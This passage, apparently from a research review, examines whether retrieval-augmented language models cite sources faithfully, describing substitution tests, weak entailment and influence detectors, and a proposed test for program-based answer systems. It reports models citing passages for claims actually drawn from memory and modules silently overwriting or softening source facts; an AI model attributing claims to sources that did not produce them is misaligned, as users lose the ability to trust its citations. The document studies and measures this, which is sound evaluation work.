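The two smallest models often did not follow the citation format. The other four cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A citation is therefore almost no indication of whether a claim came from the passages or from memory.

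The rates depend heavily on how the researchers edit the passages. At first they did not change the titles, so the text of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title. Correcting this mismatch cut the rate for the 7B Qwen model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how far the years are moved. The figures in the table come from shifts of 18 to 40 years. With shifts of only two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for the 7B Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14B one. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an absurd date is good judgment, so the results for small shifts are probably the best estimates of how often these models rely on memory.

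Even with small changes, the test shows what a model does when its memory and its sources conflict, which may differ from what it does when they agree. For 220 of the claims, the 7B model could give the original number without any passages. It switched to the false number for 191 of these when the passages changed. Its original answers to those questions could have come from memory, the passages or both.

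In about a quarter of its cases, the 14B model output the false number along with the true one and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as source-based answers. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

### Why entailment checks miss claims from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested whether a standard entailment classifier could tell memory claims from source-based ones. They measured how often it gave a random memory claim a lower support score than a random source-based claim. The classifier averaged 51% across the six models, where guessing would give 50%. Three other classifiers did little better.

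Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with that memory. This is a good explanation of normal use, where the two agree.

It doesn't fully explain the experiment, though. The researchers gave the classifier altered passages with the true number removed. A careful reader would see that a passage dating an event to 1952 doesn't support a claim that it happened in 1977. On the 7B Qwen model's answers, the classifier gave the memory claims *higher* average support than the source-based ones (0.33 compared with 0.21). So at least part of the failure came from classifiers failing to detect wrong numbers. A stronger judge might do better on altered passages, but it would still have no mismatch to detect when the source and the model's memory agree.

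Methods that test for influence did better, but not by much. The best, which compared the model's confidence in the disputed number with and without the passages, averaged 79% on the same measure. Methods that remove one passage at a time averaged about 61%, and ContextCite, tested only on the 7B Qwen model, scored 51%. Removing a passage may have little effect if another passage gives the same fact or the model remembers it. If the fact is changed everywhere it appears, the model has to give either the changed version or the one it remembers.

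Even the best detector isn't accurate enough to use for warnings. Claims made from memory are rare, so at every setting tested, more than half of the claims it flagged were based on the source. It also mainly detects whether the model *knows* a fact. Among claims that the 7B model could make without any passages, the detector's score fell to 65%.

### Looking inside a model, and removing sources

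van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that decide whether to add a citation. They gave the model the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to write the opening bracket of a citation.

The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that the model may choose its citations through a separate process alongside answering, which would help explain why planted words can change a citation without changing the answer. But the study covered one model, mostly with one document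 at a time, and did not trace how the model produced the answer, so it can't show that the two processes are separate.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) uses a simpler test. It has a 3B Qwen model answer a question from ten documents, then removes one document at a time and measures how much the answer's wording and citations change. In the paper's example, the model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the two correct documents. According to the test, one of them had only weak influence, while seven documents that the model had not cited were influential.

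This is weak evidence of unfaithful citation. The cutoff for "influential" is usually the median score for that question, so about half the documents will pass however much influence they had. The scores run from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.97 in this example, so even the lowest must have been above 0.6. Removing almost any document seems to have made the model reword its answer. The researchers also turned this test off when they ran the system on all 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate.

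### How far the results apply to larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are far less capable than the models in current search products. Only Wallat and colleagues tested a much larger model, which dates from 2024.

Larger models retain more facts from training, so they have more opportunities to answer from memory. Memory claims were more common in larger Qwen models, although the differences between the 3B, 7B and 14B versions could be due to chance. Size isn't the only factor, since Llama 3.1 8B had about twice the rate of the 7B Qwen model. Larger models may also be better at following an instruction to use only the sources, so the trend is not a reliable way to predict how often a current model answers from memory.

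The test may work less well on better models. The 14B model's objections suggest that a stronger model would often notice an altered fact, and its answers might then show more about how it handles suspicious sources than about how it normally cites. Small, plausible changes would reduce this problem. Value substitution needs only the text of the answers, so anyone could run it on a commercial model, unlike the detectors from Abbas and colleagues, which needed access to a model's word probabilities.

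When a model's memory agrees with the cited source, an entailment check cannot show which one the model used, because it only compares the answer with the source text. This limitation probably applies more widely, since it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### How memory can enter a program's answer

In GenerationPrograms, a module receives only its inputs, not the question or any other source text, and the system cites those inputs automatically. The module therefore can't write a sentence from memory and then look for a source that supports it.

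The planner could still be misled by planted words. If it chose the Batman plot summary for the question about the Joker, a compression module would receive a sentence about Batman and Robin and, if it worked correctly, return a shortened version of that sentence for the answer. The mistake would then be visible in the answer, whereas in direct citation the answer stays correct and only the citation is wrong.

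Memory can still enter in three ways.

The planner reads the question and all the source sentences before choosing which ones to use. If it learned in training that the Ohio begins in Pittsburgh, it may choose S3 because S3 matches, and skip a sentence that names another place. The sources would then not have determined the answer, but the citation to S3 would still be faithful under the definition from Wallat and colleagues, because S3 supports the finished sentence and the module wrote the sentence from it.

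If a planner writes `compression(S17, instruction="State that the river is 981 miles long.")`, the module could copy the number from the instruction without using S17. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the instructions mostly describe what to focus on and don't supply the fact. A system could guard against this by rejecting any instruction that contains a name or number missing from the chosen sentences.

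A module may replace what its source states with what its language model learned in training. *When Less is More* (2026) calls this "knowledge overwriting". In its example, a model asked to compress the false statement that Einstein was born in France writes Germany instead. Larger compression models were not reliably more faithful to the source and were more prone to this error.

A module can also change the strength of a source's claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes outputs that replace "confirmed" or "proved" with "claims" or "suggests", and attributes such changes to alignment training.

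PyRAG makes it easier for the model to answer from memory, because its `answer` function gives the model a question. The model can then ignore any passages, much as it can in direct citation.

### A substitution test for a program

No one appears to have published a planting or substitution test of GenerationPrograms, PyRAG or any other system that writes its answers by running a program. Wan and colleagues measured entailment and overlap with reference answers, and Sun and colleagues measured whether PyRAG's final answers were correct. The closest work is on TRACER, where Yu and colleagues removed cited evidence to filter the training data, but TRACER's model writes its own source records.

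Value substitution would be easy to adapt, and the trace would make the results more informative. Take a program with two calls:

`compression(fusion(S3, S17), instruction="Keep the length and the endpoints.")`

In the shortened versions of the source sentences, S3 gives the river's endpoints and S17 gives its length. Suppose the fusion combines all of this and the compression returns "The Ohio runs 981 miles from Pittsburgh to Cairo." The test changes 981 to 986 in S17, a small enough change to be plausible. (The full version of S3 also gives the length, in both miles and kilometers, so a real test would have to change those figures as well.)

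First, keep the program fixed and rerun only the two modules. It is worth running them once on the original sentences too, to make sure that they reproduce the original answer. The possible results are:

| Length in the fused sentence | Length in the final sentence | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 986 | 986 | Both modules followed their inputs, so S17 determined the number. |
| 981 | 981 | The fusion module supplied the number from memory. |
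| 986 | 981 | The compression module replaced the number from memory. |
| 986 | none | The compression dropped the length, so the final sentence can't settle the question. |

With direct citation, a tester who saw 981 in the new answer would know only that the model had ignored the sources. With a program, the trace shows which module call ignored them, and a developer could change that module's prompt or model. If the original instruction had contained "981", the number could have come from the instruction instead, so the tester would have to remove it and rerun the modules.

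A result of 986 in both sentences would show that the modules used S17, but it wouldn't show why the planner chose S17. So the next step is to give the planner the question and the altered sentences and let it write a new program:

- **The new program is the same and the answer gives 986 miles.** The whole system followed the altered source. The planner may still know the true length, but that knowledge didn't change the answer.
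- **The planner chooses S17 but writes "981 miles" in the instruction.** Memory has entered through the instruction, and the answer may give the true length while citing a sentence that contradicts it.
- **The planner leaves out S17 or the length.** It may have rejected the number because it remembers a different one. But a planner can also change its program after a trivial edit, so the tester should make some harmless changes of similar size and see how often the program changes then.

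This still might not reveal a planner that picks sentences to fit an answer it already has, because if every source gives 986, no sentence matches its memory. A better test would use questions for which exactly two source sentences give the same fact, change the fact in only one of them, and then repeat the run with the other changed instead. Over many questions, a planner that doesn't rely on memory should choose the altered sentence about as often as the unaltered one. If it nearly always chooses the sentence with the true number, whichever one that is, it is using its memory to decide which source to cite.
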